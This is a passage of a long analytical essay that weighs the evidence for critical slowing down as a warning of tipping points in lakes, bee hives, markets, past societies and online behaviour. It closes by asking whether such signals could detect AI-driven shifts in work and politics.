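Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the warning signals outdoors in an experiment published in 2011. Over three years they gradually added largemouth bass to a Michigan lake dominated by small, plankton-eating fish, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. The bass ate the small fish, which changed the whole food web. Warning signals appeared in the treated lake's algae more than a year before the shift was complete. Weather would have affected both lakes, so the comparison helps to rule it out as the cause. But there was only one lake of each kind, so the result is less secure than the one from yeast.

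These experiments are good evidence that critical slowing down occurs in living systems and can be measured. They don't show how often a signal in an unfamiliar system means that a transition is near, because the experimenters were pushing their systems towards one. The experimenters also mostly changed one driver at a time. A 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues cites a later experiment in which two drivers produced similar signals when changed separately but could produce contradictory ones when changed together.

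### Why two-thirds is too flattering

The same review is the broadest count of results so far. Dakos and colleagues screened 887 publications from 2004 onwards and kept the 229 that had applied a warning signal to real data. Of these, 67.8 per cent reported positive results, 3.4 per cent negative, 24.7 per cent mixed and 4.8 per cent inconclusive.

A "positive" result here means that the researchers found a warning, and most of them were looking back at a transition they already knew about. The 67.8 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often alarms proved right or how likely the next transition is to give a warning.

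Publication bias probably inflates the figure as well, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Suppose a signal appears before half of all transitions, and 200 teams each study one transition. If journals publish all 100 successes but only 20 of the failures, 83 per cent of the published studies will be positive, a ratio of five to one. The ratio in the review is 20 to one. Publication bias would have to be extreme to produce that ratio from a signal that worked half the time, so many of the successes are probably real. But a team that tries several indicators on several datasets will rarely see all of them fail, so the failures it does find count as "mixed" results rather than negative ones.

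The review found 65 indicators, 44 of which appeared in only one paper. The rarely used ones tended to have positive results, whereas the most widely used, such as variance and autocorrelation, had results of every kind. Dakos and colleagues suggest that an indicator designed for one system may work better there. This pattern would also appear if researchers fitted an indicator to a known case and nobody tried it on another.

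Choosing cases because they tipped creates a further bias, which *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares to a mistake made in court. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a conviction based on a calculation that fewer than one person in 12 million would match a description of the culprit. Even if an innocent person is very unlikely to match, someone who searches through millions of people may well find one who does. Likewise, someone who searches history for sudden shifts will find some that happened by chance, with no threshold approaching.

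Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They held all conditions constant, so its resilience never declined, but in 266 runs the population still collapsed by chance. They examined the record up to just before each collapse, as a researcher with historical data would, and found rising variance and autocorrelation more often than in other runs of the same model.

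A population can escape its basin by chance only if it moves a long way in one direction before the usual recovery pulls it back. Successive observations on the way out resemble one another, which raises the autocorrelation, and they lie far from the average, which raises the variance. But the tendency to recover was still strong when these signals appeared, and most populations in that position would have recovered, so the collapse should not count as a successful warning.

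A stricter method, which fits a model of an approaching fold to the data, detected no significant trend in any of the 266 cases. Boettiger and Hastings don't claim that this method is immune to the bias, and their preferred solution is replicated experiments, where researchers can report every run, whether or not it ended in collapse.

### Field tests with both outcomes

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) tested variance and autocorrelation as warning signals in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?* They used 126 records of abundance from British lakes and the North Sea, covering 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds, and lasting 39 years on average. They defined a turning point as a significant change in the long-term trend and found none in 72 per cent of the records. In the rest, they checked whether a warning had appeared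 in the ten years before each turning point.

| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a turning point | 16 | 19 |
| Warning, no turning point | 90 | 72 |
| Turning point, no warning | 64 | 61 |
| Total | 170 | 152 |

Burthe and colleagues report these results as 9 per cent true positives for variance and 13 per cent for autocorrelation. Those percentages look worse than an ordinary success rate would, because the totals leave out the quiet periods in which the indicators correctly gave no warning. The indicators still performed poorly, since only 15 per cent of the variance warnings and 21 per cent of the autocorrelation warnings came before a turning point, and about four-fifths of turning points had no warning.

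The test was in some ways unfair to the theory. A growing population that levels off has a turning point but may not have lost any stability. Burthe and colleagues answer that slowing down should precede many smooth transitions too, which is true but doesn't cover every change of trend. They also counted both the start and the end of a rise in an indicator as warnings, and they filled uneven gaps in 85 of the records by interpolation, which can itself create autocorrelation. So the study is strong evidence against applying these indicators routinely to ordinary monitoring data, but weaker evidence about what happens before a true critical transition.

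Alena Gsell and colleagues avoided the first of these problems in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (2016) by choosing five freshwater ecosystems that had undergone sudden, lasting shifts. They tried four common indicators and found warnings in some cases, but these were ambiguous. Responding to the study in Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, Marten Scheffer said that nobody can ever predict a shift, because chance always plays a part, and that his group now speaks of "indicators of resilience" instead of early-warning signals. The claim that the indicators measure resilience is easier to defend than the claim that they warn of a coming shift, but it is also harder to prove wrong, since a fragile system that never tips doesn't count against it.

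O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, went further in separating critical transitions from other abrupt changes. They classified the algae and the animal plankton in each of nine lakes separately. To count as a critical transition, a change had to be abrupt both over time and in relation to the lake's temperature and nutrients. The data also had to form two clusters and show signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 groups met these conditions, which gave 44 individual series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not.

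The best method combined several kinds of plankton into one indicator. It classified a time series correctly with a probability of 0.59 in monthly data and 0.71 in yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss. The standard method, a sliding window on a single series, scored 0.29 in yearly data. These figures probably overstate the methods' accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues first chose the way of preparing the data that gave the best predictions for the lakes that tipped.

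The researchers admit that their classification of the lakes is a best guess, because observations alone can't show which changes were critical transitions. They also tested every kind of plankton they could, although some kinds may not show critical slowing down even when the lake as a whole is about to tip. A lake manager would face the same two problems.

The most recent field test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), used data from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites infested five colonies, which eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, so temperature is a rough guide to a colony's strength.

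Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, but similar trends appeared in the hives that survived. Someone who looked only at the collapsed hives might have reported a success. Proverbio and colleagues measured how well each indicator distinguished the two groups using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case that tipped scores higher on the indicator than a randomly chosen case that did not. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

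| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group, chance alone would typically shift such a score by almost 0.2, so none of these values differs clearly from 0.5. The plain average did at least as well as the indicators derived from theory, but it wasn't good either. Hives cool in autumn whether or not the colony is dying, and at the cut-off that Proverbio and colleagues judged best for the daily data, the average gave an alarm in three of the five hives that collapsed and in all five that survived.

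Their models suggest why the signals failed. A simulated colony recovers more slowly as it approaches collapse, though the threshold is a smoother kind than a fold. But with one year of data, no lasting, statistically significant signal appeared, however often they sampled. Detection took about 1,600 days of data, and the mites can destroy a colony in one or two years, so a real slowdown can be useless as a warning. Proverbio and colleagues still think an imperfect alarm a month ahead could help a beekeeper if it allows preventive action.

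More data wouldn't prevent every failure. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that quite simple ecological models can collapse while the usual indicators stay flat. In a system with several variables, the slowdown affects a particular combination of them. If random shocks rarely push the system in that direction, or if researchers measure a variable that plays little part in it, they will see nothing unusual.

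The indicators can move the wrong way. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe models in which recovery speeds up before a transition. In terms of the ball in the valley, the driver makes the valley narrower and its sides steeper. Small disturbances then die away faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall, even as the edge of the basin gets closer. False alarms can also be systematic. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always produce warning signals but have no critical transition.

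### Rare transitions and false alarms

Even a fairly good signal gives mostly false alarms if transitions are rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of the periods someone monitors come just before a transition. The signal appears in 60 per cent of those periods, and also in 20 per cent of all the others. Out of 1,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Transition follows | No transition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
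| Alarm | 12 | 196 | 208 |
| No alarm | 8 | 784 | 792 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 208 alarms, about 6 per cent, are true. An alarm still raises the probability of a transition from 2 to 6 per cent, while the absence of one lowers it to 1 per cent.

The same signal would look far better in an experiment where half the systems tip, because 75 per cent of its alarms would be true. This is one reason laboratory success doesn't carry over to monitoring. An experimenter knows that a collapse is likely, but *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that a wildlife manager has to judge a population whose fate is unknown.

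Detecting more transitions would help less than reducing false alarms. If the signal detected all 20 transitions instead of 12, still only 9 per cent of alarms would be true. If it still detected only 12, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20 per cent to 1.2 per cent for half of the alarms to be true, which is far below the rate in any of the field tests.

### Machine-learned detectors

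O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a machine-learned detector, on lake data. In monthly data, one version detected 92 per cent of the series that led to a critical transition but gave false alarms for 80 per cent of those that did not. The version trained on rescaled data detected only 12 per cent of the transitions and gave false alarms for 23 per cent of the other series. If 2 per cent of periods precede a transition, an alarm from the first version would raise the estimated probability of a transition only to 2.3 per cent, and an alarm from the second would lower it to about 1 per cent.

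EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it with data that resemble the system being studied. O'Brien and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to know how well it worked without tuning. Tuning might well improve the results, but it requires realistic simulations of the lake, and O'Brien and colleagues ask whether a detector would then add much to what the simulations already show.

Du Plessis and colleagues report that newer detectors can catch more transitions with fewer false alarms than methods based on slowing down, though they are less dependable in systems unlike those in their training data. Researchers can now also examine which parts of a record triggered a detector's alarm. Some are training networks to estimate the remaining distance to the threshold or the time until tipping, which is more useful than a yes-or-no warning. Du Plessis and colleagues stress that the training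 data must include a representative range of systems that don't tip. The older indicators failed to meet the same requirement in the field, and nobody yet has a broad enough collection of real cases to meet it.

### From trends to forecasts

Researchers in this field mostly report trends, such as rising autocorrelation, without predicting what will happen or when. No one can disprove a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore want researchers to forecast whether a system will tip within a fixed period, such as the next 20 to 50 years for the Atlantic overturning circulation.

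One way to predict tipping uses the recovery rate, whose square falls in a straight line near a fold. A forecaster extends the line to the end of the period and predicts tipping if it falls below a chosen cut-off. A higher cut-off catches more transitions but also gives more false alarms, and the AUC summarises that trade-off across all cut-offs.

The percentage of correct forecasts is a bad measure. In the example with 1,000 periods, a detector that never gave an alarm would be right 98 per cent of the time, and the signal only 80 per cent. Du Plessis and colleagues instead recommend informedness, which is the share of transitions caught plus the share of other periods correctly dismissed, minus one. A perfect detector scores 1, and a useless one, such as the detector that never gives an alarm, scores 0. The signal in the example scores 0.4. In the monthly lake data, the two versions of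 EWSNet score 0.12 and −0.11.

Forecasts that give a probability need a different measure, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a transition, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. In the example, a forecaster who always gives a 2 per cent chance scores 0.0196. One who gives 100 per cent after an alarm and 0 per cent otherwise scores 0.204, about ten times as high. One who gives 6 per cent after an alarm and 1 per cent otherwise scores 0.0192, only slightly better than ignoring the signal.

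The value of such a weak signal depends on how people can respond. Du Plessis and colleagues observe that if a precaution costs nothing, people should take it without waiting for a warning. Suppose that each response has a cost and always prevents the transition. In the example, acting on alarms means 208 responses to prevent 12 transitions, which is worthwhile only if a transition would do more than about 17 times as much damage as a response costs. Above 99 times, it is better to respond in every period, because the 8 transitions without an alarm are then worth preventing too. Between those two values, the signal is useful even though 94 per cent of its alarms are false.

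Scoring a forecast requires many outcomes, and a system such as the Atlantic circulation produces at most one in a lifetime. Forecasters can test their methods on simulations and past transitions instead, but the scores depend on how closely those resemble the present system. Du Plessis and colleagues cite a simple model that gives a 15 per cent probability of a partial collapse of the circulation within 100 years, triggered by random variation in fresh water. Although that forecast is specific, a century of observations could do little to show whether 15 per cent was right.

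## Warning signals in financial, historical and political records

Warning signals should be easier to test in stock markets than in the Atlantic circulation, because markets crash every decade or two and exchanges have published daily prices for more than a century. Markets are also human systems, so they are a fairer test than lakes or beehives of premise 5, that no reliable warning arrives in time.

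### Crashes without slowing down

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, studied the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and four other American and European indices before the later crashes. They ended each record at the market's peak, at least a month before the crash, to avoid counting the crash itself as a warning. Variance rose strongly before the crashes, but autocorrelation showed little or no trend.

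Larger shocks raise variance but not autocorrelation. Guttal and colleagues therefore conclude that growing shocks push a market out of its stable state while it is still far from a fold, a kind of noise-induced tipping.

Another possibility is that share prices have no stable state. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, point out that economists usually model a share's underlying value as a random walk, in which each day's value is the previous day's plus an unpredictable change. Nothing pulls a random walk back to a resting level, so its autocorrelation is always close to 1 and has little room to rise.

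Rising variance could still be a useful alarm, whatever causes it. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods when variance rose strongly. They match nine of these to a crisis and count seven as false alarms, but their criteria for a match are loose. One signal began more than three years before the 1929 crash and another more than four years before the 2000 crash, and they match a third to a crisis in Israel. If a signal has to begin within a year of the crisis, only seven of the 16 qualify, including the Israeli one.

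In September 2015, variance was rising in the NASDAQ and the main German index, and they wrote that a crisis could be imminent if the rise continued for a few months. Neither market crashed on the scale of 2008 in the next four years.

Diks and colleagues tested six financial series before four crises. They calculated three indicators over the last 200 and the last 500 trading days, giving 36 trends. By the standard test for Kendall's τ, 35 were significant at the 10 per cent level, but 22 of those went in the wrong direction. The researchers then compared the trends with those in artificial price series built by drawing real daily changes at random. Only two rises remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and one of these disappeared when they corrected a flaw in its measurement.

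The one remaining positive result is the rise in autocorrelation in the 200 days before the crash of October 1987. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 36 tests, and autocorrelation fell when measured over 500 days. Global Tipping Points (2023), a large review of tipping research, nevertheless presents the analysis of this one crash as a sign that the approach has promise in finance.

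Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, suspected that many failures of such signals come from measuring too seldom. They used a record of individual trades of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the Japanese yen. Warnings worked best with prices sampled every 15 to 30 seconds and became unreliable at intervals longer than about two minutes. An unusually large price move was 1.7 to 11.9 times as likely within a day of a warning as at other times, depending on the currencies and the indicator.

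These figures are probably too good, because Wen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best predictions in the same data. Their "large" moves were the biggest 5 per cent, which need not involve a second stable state. Turbulent markets also tend to stay turbulent, so rising variance would predict large moves even if recovery from shocks had not slowed.

The finding about sampling is more useful. The largest crash in the data took 10 to 15 minutes, so the best sampling interval was between a sixtieth and a twentieth of that time. As a rough guide, the same proportion would mean measuring a ten-year social shift every two to six months. Many social surveys are yearly or less frequent.

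### Timber and radiocarbon

Archaeological records are much longer and cover the rise and fall of whole societies. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) analyses timber from Pueblo settlements in the American Southwest, using tree rings to identify the exact year people felled each tree. The record covers 800 years and five transformations, when people stopped building and later adopted new kinds of settlement, architecture and pottery. Before four of the five, the number of trees felled each year became more variable and more strongly autocorrelated. The researchers estimated a 0.4 per cent probability that such a set of rises in autocorrelation would occur by chance.

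Drought alone can't explain the transformations, because bad years for maize occurred throughout the record and most didn't lead to a collapse. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that unrest took longer to fade after each successive setback. In their model, a person's wish for change depends on how serious the society's problems are and on what everyone else thinks. If other people's opinions have enough influence, the model has two stable states, one in which most people are content and one in which most want change.

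Tree felling is a very indirect measure of discontent, as the researchers acknowledge. They also looked for signals while construction was growing, and growth alone can produce the same signals. Suppose building activity always fluctuates by 20 per cent around its trend, with an autocorrelation of 0.5. If archaeologists recover about ten dated trees per year, chance differences in survival add enough noise to reduce the measured autocorrelation to 0.14. With 100 trees per year, the noise matters less and the measured value rises to 0.40. The variance also rises, although the society is no less resilient. The study's surrogate series would not reveal this problem because their noise level stays constant over time.

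The exception is the best-known case, the final departure of the farming population in the late 1200s. Scheffer and colleagues found no warning signal before it, so they attribute it to drought and outside pressure. They may be right, but if a missing signal always means an outside cause, the theory can never be shown wrong. All the periods they studied also ended with a collapse in construction, so the record contains no long-lasting period for comparison.

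Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan reported similar signals in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (2016). They estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates for each period, and found rising autocorrelation and variance before the collapse in seven of nine regions. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that such estimates agree with the ages of skeletons in cemeteries, which gives the method some independent support. But a radiocarbon date is typically uncertain by decades or more, which spreads each find over many years and makes neighbouring years look alike. Downey and colleagues used simulations to argue that dating errors and uneven sampling are unlikely to explain their result.

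In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) looked for signals before two transformations that happened at about the same time in the American Southwest. Global Tipping Points cites the study as showing that variance in settlement size is a "reliable indicator" of collapse, but two cases are too few to show that.

### Vaccines and electric cars

Online behaviour provides daily data about living people. In *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (2017), Demetri Pananos and colleagues classified tweets about the measles vaccine by sentiment and tracked Google searches about measles. Signs of slowing down grew for several years before the outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014, while vaccination was declining. They receded after the outbreak. The researchers concluded that the population had been approaching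 a tipping point into widespread vaccine refusal, and that the outbreak frightened people into moving away from it.

A sceptic could call the same record a false alarm, since widespread refusal didn't follow. Tweets are also hard to interpret. Global Tipping Points notes that their autocorrelation can rise simply because a holiday or another event is approaching.

The same review proposes using the signals to find desirable transitions, with electric cars as its example. Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, tested this on data from Auto Trader, a British website that mostly advertises used cars. From 2018 to mid-2023 they tracked the daily share of advert views that went to electric cars. Interest jumped after five events and then fell back. It took more than six times as long to fall back after fuel prices rose in June 2022 as after the government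 brought forward its ban on new petrol cars in November 2020. Autocorrelation and variance also rose.

These events differ in kind, which weakens the comparison. An announcement is news for a few days, but fuel can stay expensive for weeks, so interest may have lasted longer because its cause lasted longer. Boulton and colleagues also tested significance by shuffling the data, which overstates it. When they divided the adverts by price, most trends for cheaper cars were upward but not significant. They also mention a simpler explanation for the 2023 jump in interest in some price bands, which is that many three-year leases ended and the extra supply of used electric cars pushed prices down.

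newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026) reports that a later study found the same patterns in the market share of conventional cars in Europe and China just before the pandemic. Sales of those cars began their lasting decline around 2019, so the signal would have given little notice. It also can't support the headline's claim that the change is irreversible, because slowing down carries no information about the way back.

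### No negative results

In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found that only 3.4 per cent of 229 papers across all fields reported negative results. None of these were in the social sciences, which accounted for about 27 of the papers. At the overall rate, a set of 27 would contain no negative results about 40 per cent of the time, so their absence is weak evidence that the social sciences differ from other fields.

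The shortage of negative results is partly due to the review's "mixed" category. Guttal and colleagues found that the theory's central prediction failed in five stock markets, but the review counts their study as mixed rather than negative because variance still rose.

Publication bias probably accounts for much of the rest. A researcher who picks a famous upheaval and finds no warning signal in one data series can easily decide it was the wrong series and try another. Researchers have even less reason to publish an analysis of a country that had no upheaval.

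The 27 papers, found in a search that ended in April 2023, also range from finance to politics and transport, so few of them cover political instability, polarisation or trust. A related 2022 study by Timothy Lenton, Chris Boulton and Marten Scheffer measured how fast COVID-19 cases and deaths fell from their peaks in more than 150 countries. They fell faster where more people said that others could be trusted. The study measures recovery in human societies directly, but it ranks countries by resilience to one kind of shock and doesn't test whether any of them was about to tip.

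### What counts as the state

Researchers have no agreed measure of the state of a society, so they can easily try another time series. Global Tipping Points uses a fishing community as an example. The fish stock can collapse, people can give up fishing for other work, and the community can stop thinking of itself as a fishing community, but these changes need not happen together. Subsidies might keep boats at sea after the stock has collapsed, or tourism might draw people away while fish are still plentiful. In either case, the old identity might last another generation. A correct warning about one of these changes might therefore not indicate whether or when the other two will happen.

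Some of the three are also easier to measure than others. Biologists can count fish every year, but finding out how people see themselves usually takes interviews, which are too expensive to repeat often. According to Global Tipping Points, it is unlikely that anyone would have regular enough data to say when the social changes occurred. Text may help, since researchers have trained software to recognise from people's writing whether they are thinking of themselves as parents or as feminists.

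Global Tipping Points reports that in several models linking an ecosystem to the people who use it, only the social data series gave reliable warnings. These series included the share of people who favour conservation and the profits of those who harvest the resource. If this holds outside models, monitoring the people who use an ecosystem might give better warning than monitoring the ecosystem itself.

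Most social series, however, are short. Thirty yearly surveys split into two windows give 15 observations in each, and an autocorrelation estimated from 15 observations is typically off by about 0.25. An error that large could easily hide a real loss of resilience. Statistical agencies also revise economic figures for years, so the newest figures contain different errors from the older ones. This can change the indicators at the end of the record, where a warning would appear.

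Several drivers usually act at once. Interest in electric cars depends on fuel prices, battery costs, charging points and government policy. Dakos and colleagues suggest calculating the same indicators for the drivers. If fuel prices also became more autocorrelated over the same period, the signal in the car market might only reflect them. But this check assumes that the system doesn't affect the driver. That assumption is reasonable for fuel prices and British car adverts, but not for government policy and public trust, which influence each other.

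### Warnings that change the outcome

Unlike a lake, a society can change in response to a forecast. Diks and colleagues worry that people who learn of a coming financial crisis may panic and bring it on sooner. People may also prevent the crisis, and either reaction distorts the warning signal's track record.

The signal in the earlier example gives 208 alarms in 1,000 periods. Twelve of them come before a transition, and another eight transitions occur without an alarm. The table shows what happens if someone publishes the alarms.

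| Reaction to the alarms | Transitions after an alarm | Alarms that come true | All transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6% | 20 |
| People prevent ten of the 12 | 2 | 1% | 10 |
| Panic turns 20 false alarms into transitions | 32 | 15% | 40 |

Someone who judged the two signals by their accuracy would keep the harmful one. The signal that doubles the number of transitions now looks more accurate than before, while the one that halves the number looks worthless, because a transition is no more likely after its alarm than without one.

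Whether a warning hastens a transition or helps prevent it depends largely on what each person gains by acting. Depositors who hear that a bank may fail do best to withdraw their money before others do, and these withdrawals can ruin the bank. News that measles is spreading gives parents more reason to vaccinate their children, which slows the spread. A warning can also have both effects, for instance when it prompts depositors to withdraw their money and the central bank to lend to the bank.

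A warning can itself be a shock, so the damage it does depends on the system's resilience. A sound bank may survive a false rumour, while a true warning can destroy a weak one. Keeping a warning secret avoids panic, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the warning and the public from responding.

When a predicted crisis doesn't happen, the forecaster can always claim that the warning prevented it. Global Tipping Points lists Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction of mass famine among the failed predictions that have made the public distrustful. Ehrlich's warning can't explain much of the outcome, because the high-yield crops that helped feed a growing population were already spreading when he wrote. To distinguish an averted transition from a false alarm, researchers need to know what people did after the warning and how similar places fared without one. Studies of past crises and vanished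 societies can't make this distinction, because nobody received the warnings at the time.

### Hidden preferences

People sometimes hide what a forecaster needs to measure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), a study of the East European revolutions of 1989, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people under a repressive government hide their real opinions, a practice he called preference falsification. Like Granovetter's rioters, they have thresholds for joining in, but Kuran stressed that nobody can see these thresholds, and that growing discontent can lower them for years while public behaviour stays the same.

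In a hypothetical group of ten people, one always protests, and each of the other nine would join only if eight people were already protesting. If discontent then spreads until two would be enough, an observer still counts one protester, but a single extra protester would now bring out everyone else. The nine can't foresee this either, because each knows only their own threshold. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans, taken soon after their revolution, in which 76 per cent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

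A warning signal could still exist. In a large population, small protests might grow bigger and last longer as thresholds fell, which would be a form of slowing down. But a forecaster would have to find the signal in behaviour that people don't disguise, such as anonymous searches or applications to emigrate. Opinion polls and elections would be poor sources if people falsify their answers and votes.

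Kuran's theory also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the old government has fallen, people can safely reveal their grievances, and some exaggerate them to please the new rulers, so historians find abundant evidence of discontent. A researcher who tested a warning signal on memoirs and interviews from the 1990s might well find that it predicted the revolutions of 1989, but no forecaster could have collected that information in 1988.

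## Whether the signals could be detected in AI-driven change

Critical slowing down gives a usable warning if the driver follows a slow, steady trend through a fold, the shocks are small and the data are plentiful. AI-driven change fits these conditions badly, although some groups of workers fit them better than whole societies do. A few other measures of resilience need neither long records nor a slow driver.

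### A fast driver and a slow society

For the signals to be detectable, the driver has to change slowly compared with the system's own recovery, so that the system stays near its stable state as that state weakens. But AI is improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluator METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. They measure length by how long a skilled person would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, though the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

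Labour markets take years to adjust. The American areas that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports still had depressed employment nine years after the surge in competition levelled off.

Lambiotte simulated what happens when the driver changes faster than the population can respond. With 2 per cent of choices made at random, the upper fold is at a benefit of 0.82. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and the benefit climbs from 0.1 to 1.2 over 70 years, adoption passes one half at a benefit of 0.86, just above the fold. If the same climb takes two years, adoption passes one half only at 1.11, more than six months after the fold. Over those two years, quarterly data would provide only five or six observations before the fold, too few to estimate a trend in autocorrelation.

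But the driver in these models is the benefit of using AI, and a tenfold increase in task length may hardly change that benefit for a nurse. If each doubling of task length adds the same small amount to the benefit, the driver rises steadily and perhaps slowly. Nobody has measured how task length affects the benefit, so the driver may rise slowly enough for the signals to be detected in some occupations and too fast in others.

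People also take up AI more slowly than it improves. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports survey figures showing that 40.7 per cent of employed Americans used AI for work in November 2025 and 45.2 per cent in May 2026. At METR's pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would have roughly tripled over those six months. In May, workers used AI for 6.3 per cent of all work hours, or about a seventh of the working time of those who used it.

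Other measures give quite different pictures:

- SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots, for any purpose, at 65 per cent of adults, up from 52 per cent three months earlier.
- Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August.
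- Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a two-year study in which 28 per cent of employees said they used AI at least weekly.
- Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 45 per cent of workers used AI for work at least monthly. Nine per cent said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

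Light use is therefore spreading gradually at work while heavy use is growing fast, so a forecaster could conclude that change was slow or fast depending on which one they chose as the state. The 6.3 per cent of work hours is not directly comparable with the adoption model in which about 5 per cent of people use AI just before the jump, because the model describes one kind of task. A national average of 6.3 per cent could combine programmers who have already tipped with many occupations that are far from a fold.

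### Large shocks and a changing trend

AI companies release new models and cut prices on particular days, which affects users everywhere at once. The driver therefore moves in steps, and the shocks are large and correlated across firms. Labour data also contain much larger shocks unrelated to AI, such as the loss of about 20 million American jobs in April 2020. Variance will be very high in any ten-year window that includes that month, and it will drop sharply when the month leaves the window in 2030, regardless of how AI is affecting employment.

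The trend in the driver is also unsteady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI capability have improved faster since 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length. The speed-up may be smaller in areas where answers are harder to check than in programming and mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research.

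AI progress, the driver here, may have a reinforcing feedback of its own. A forecaster who extrapolates a falling recovery rate to zero assumes that the driver will keep its present speed. If that method puts a threshold ten years away and the driver then doubles its speed, the threshold is five years away. The forecaster may also be unable to check whether the driver is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

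An accelerating driver resembles a chain of two systems, in which AI research speeds up first and then pushes employment or politics past a threshold. Ashwin and colleagues found cases where early warning was possible for the first system in such a chain but not for the second. If the same is true here, employment data might look stable until shortly before a shift, and it would be more informative to look inside the AI companies.

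### How long the record has to be

Suppose an analyst has twenty years of quarterly data and splits them into two windows of 40 observations. The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation φ, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about

√((1 − φ²)/40)

The standard error is 0.15 when φ is 0.37 and 0.12 when φ is 0.65. These were the autocorrelations in the earlier example when the driver p was 0 and when it was 0.30, which is more than three-quarters of the way to the fold. The autocorrelation rises by 0.28, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.12²), or 0.19, so the rise is only about 1.5 standard errors. An analyst who accepted a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would miss the rise more often than not.

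Measuring more often helps only a little. With monthly data over the same twenty years, the same loss of resilience appears as a rise in autocorrelation from 0.72 to 0.87, which is 1.9 standard errors. Even continuous measurement would raise this only to about 2.1. If the system takes months to recover, two readings taken a day apart are almost the same, so the second adds little information. However many readings there are, the standard error of the estimated recovery rate is at least about √(2r/T), where r is the recovery rate and T is the length of the window.

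The record must therefore be much longer than the system's recovery time, the time a disturbance takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size. Each window has to last about 55 recovery times to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting this loss of resilience with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. That is about 13 months for a group with a recovery time of one week, but it would be 110 years for a labour market if its recovery time were two years.

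This suggests looking for the signal in small groups that adapt fast and leave detailed records, such as programmers on a shared platform or freelancers in an online marketplace. The method is very unlikely to warn of changes in a whole society's income or politics. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) reports a similar result for food security, where soil-moisture readings taken every 3.5 days warned of crises better than coarser data. Food crises develop over a season, so a few years of satellite data can cover several.

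### Candidate series

| Series | Frequency and length | Possible state | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment by occupation | Monthly for decades, with several changes of category | Share of people in jobs exposed to AI | Recessions and the 2020 pandemic |
| US job-finding rate | Monthly since 1990 | How fast unemployed people return to work | The business cycle |
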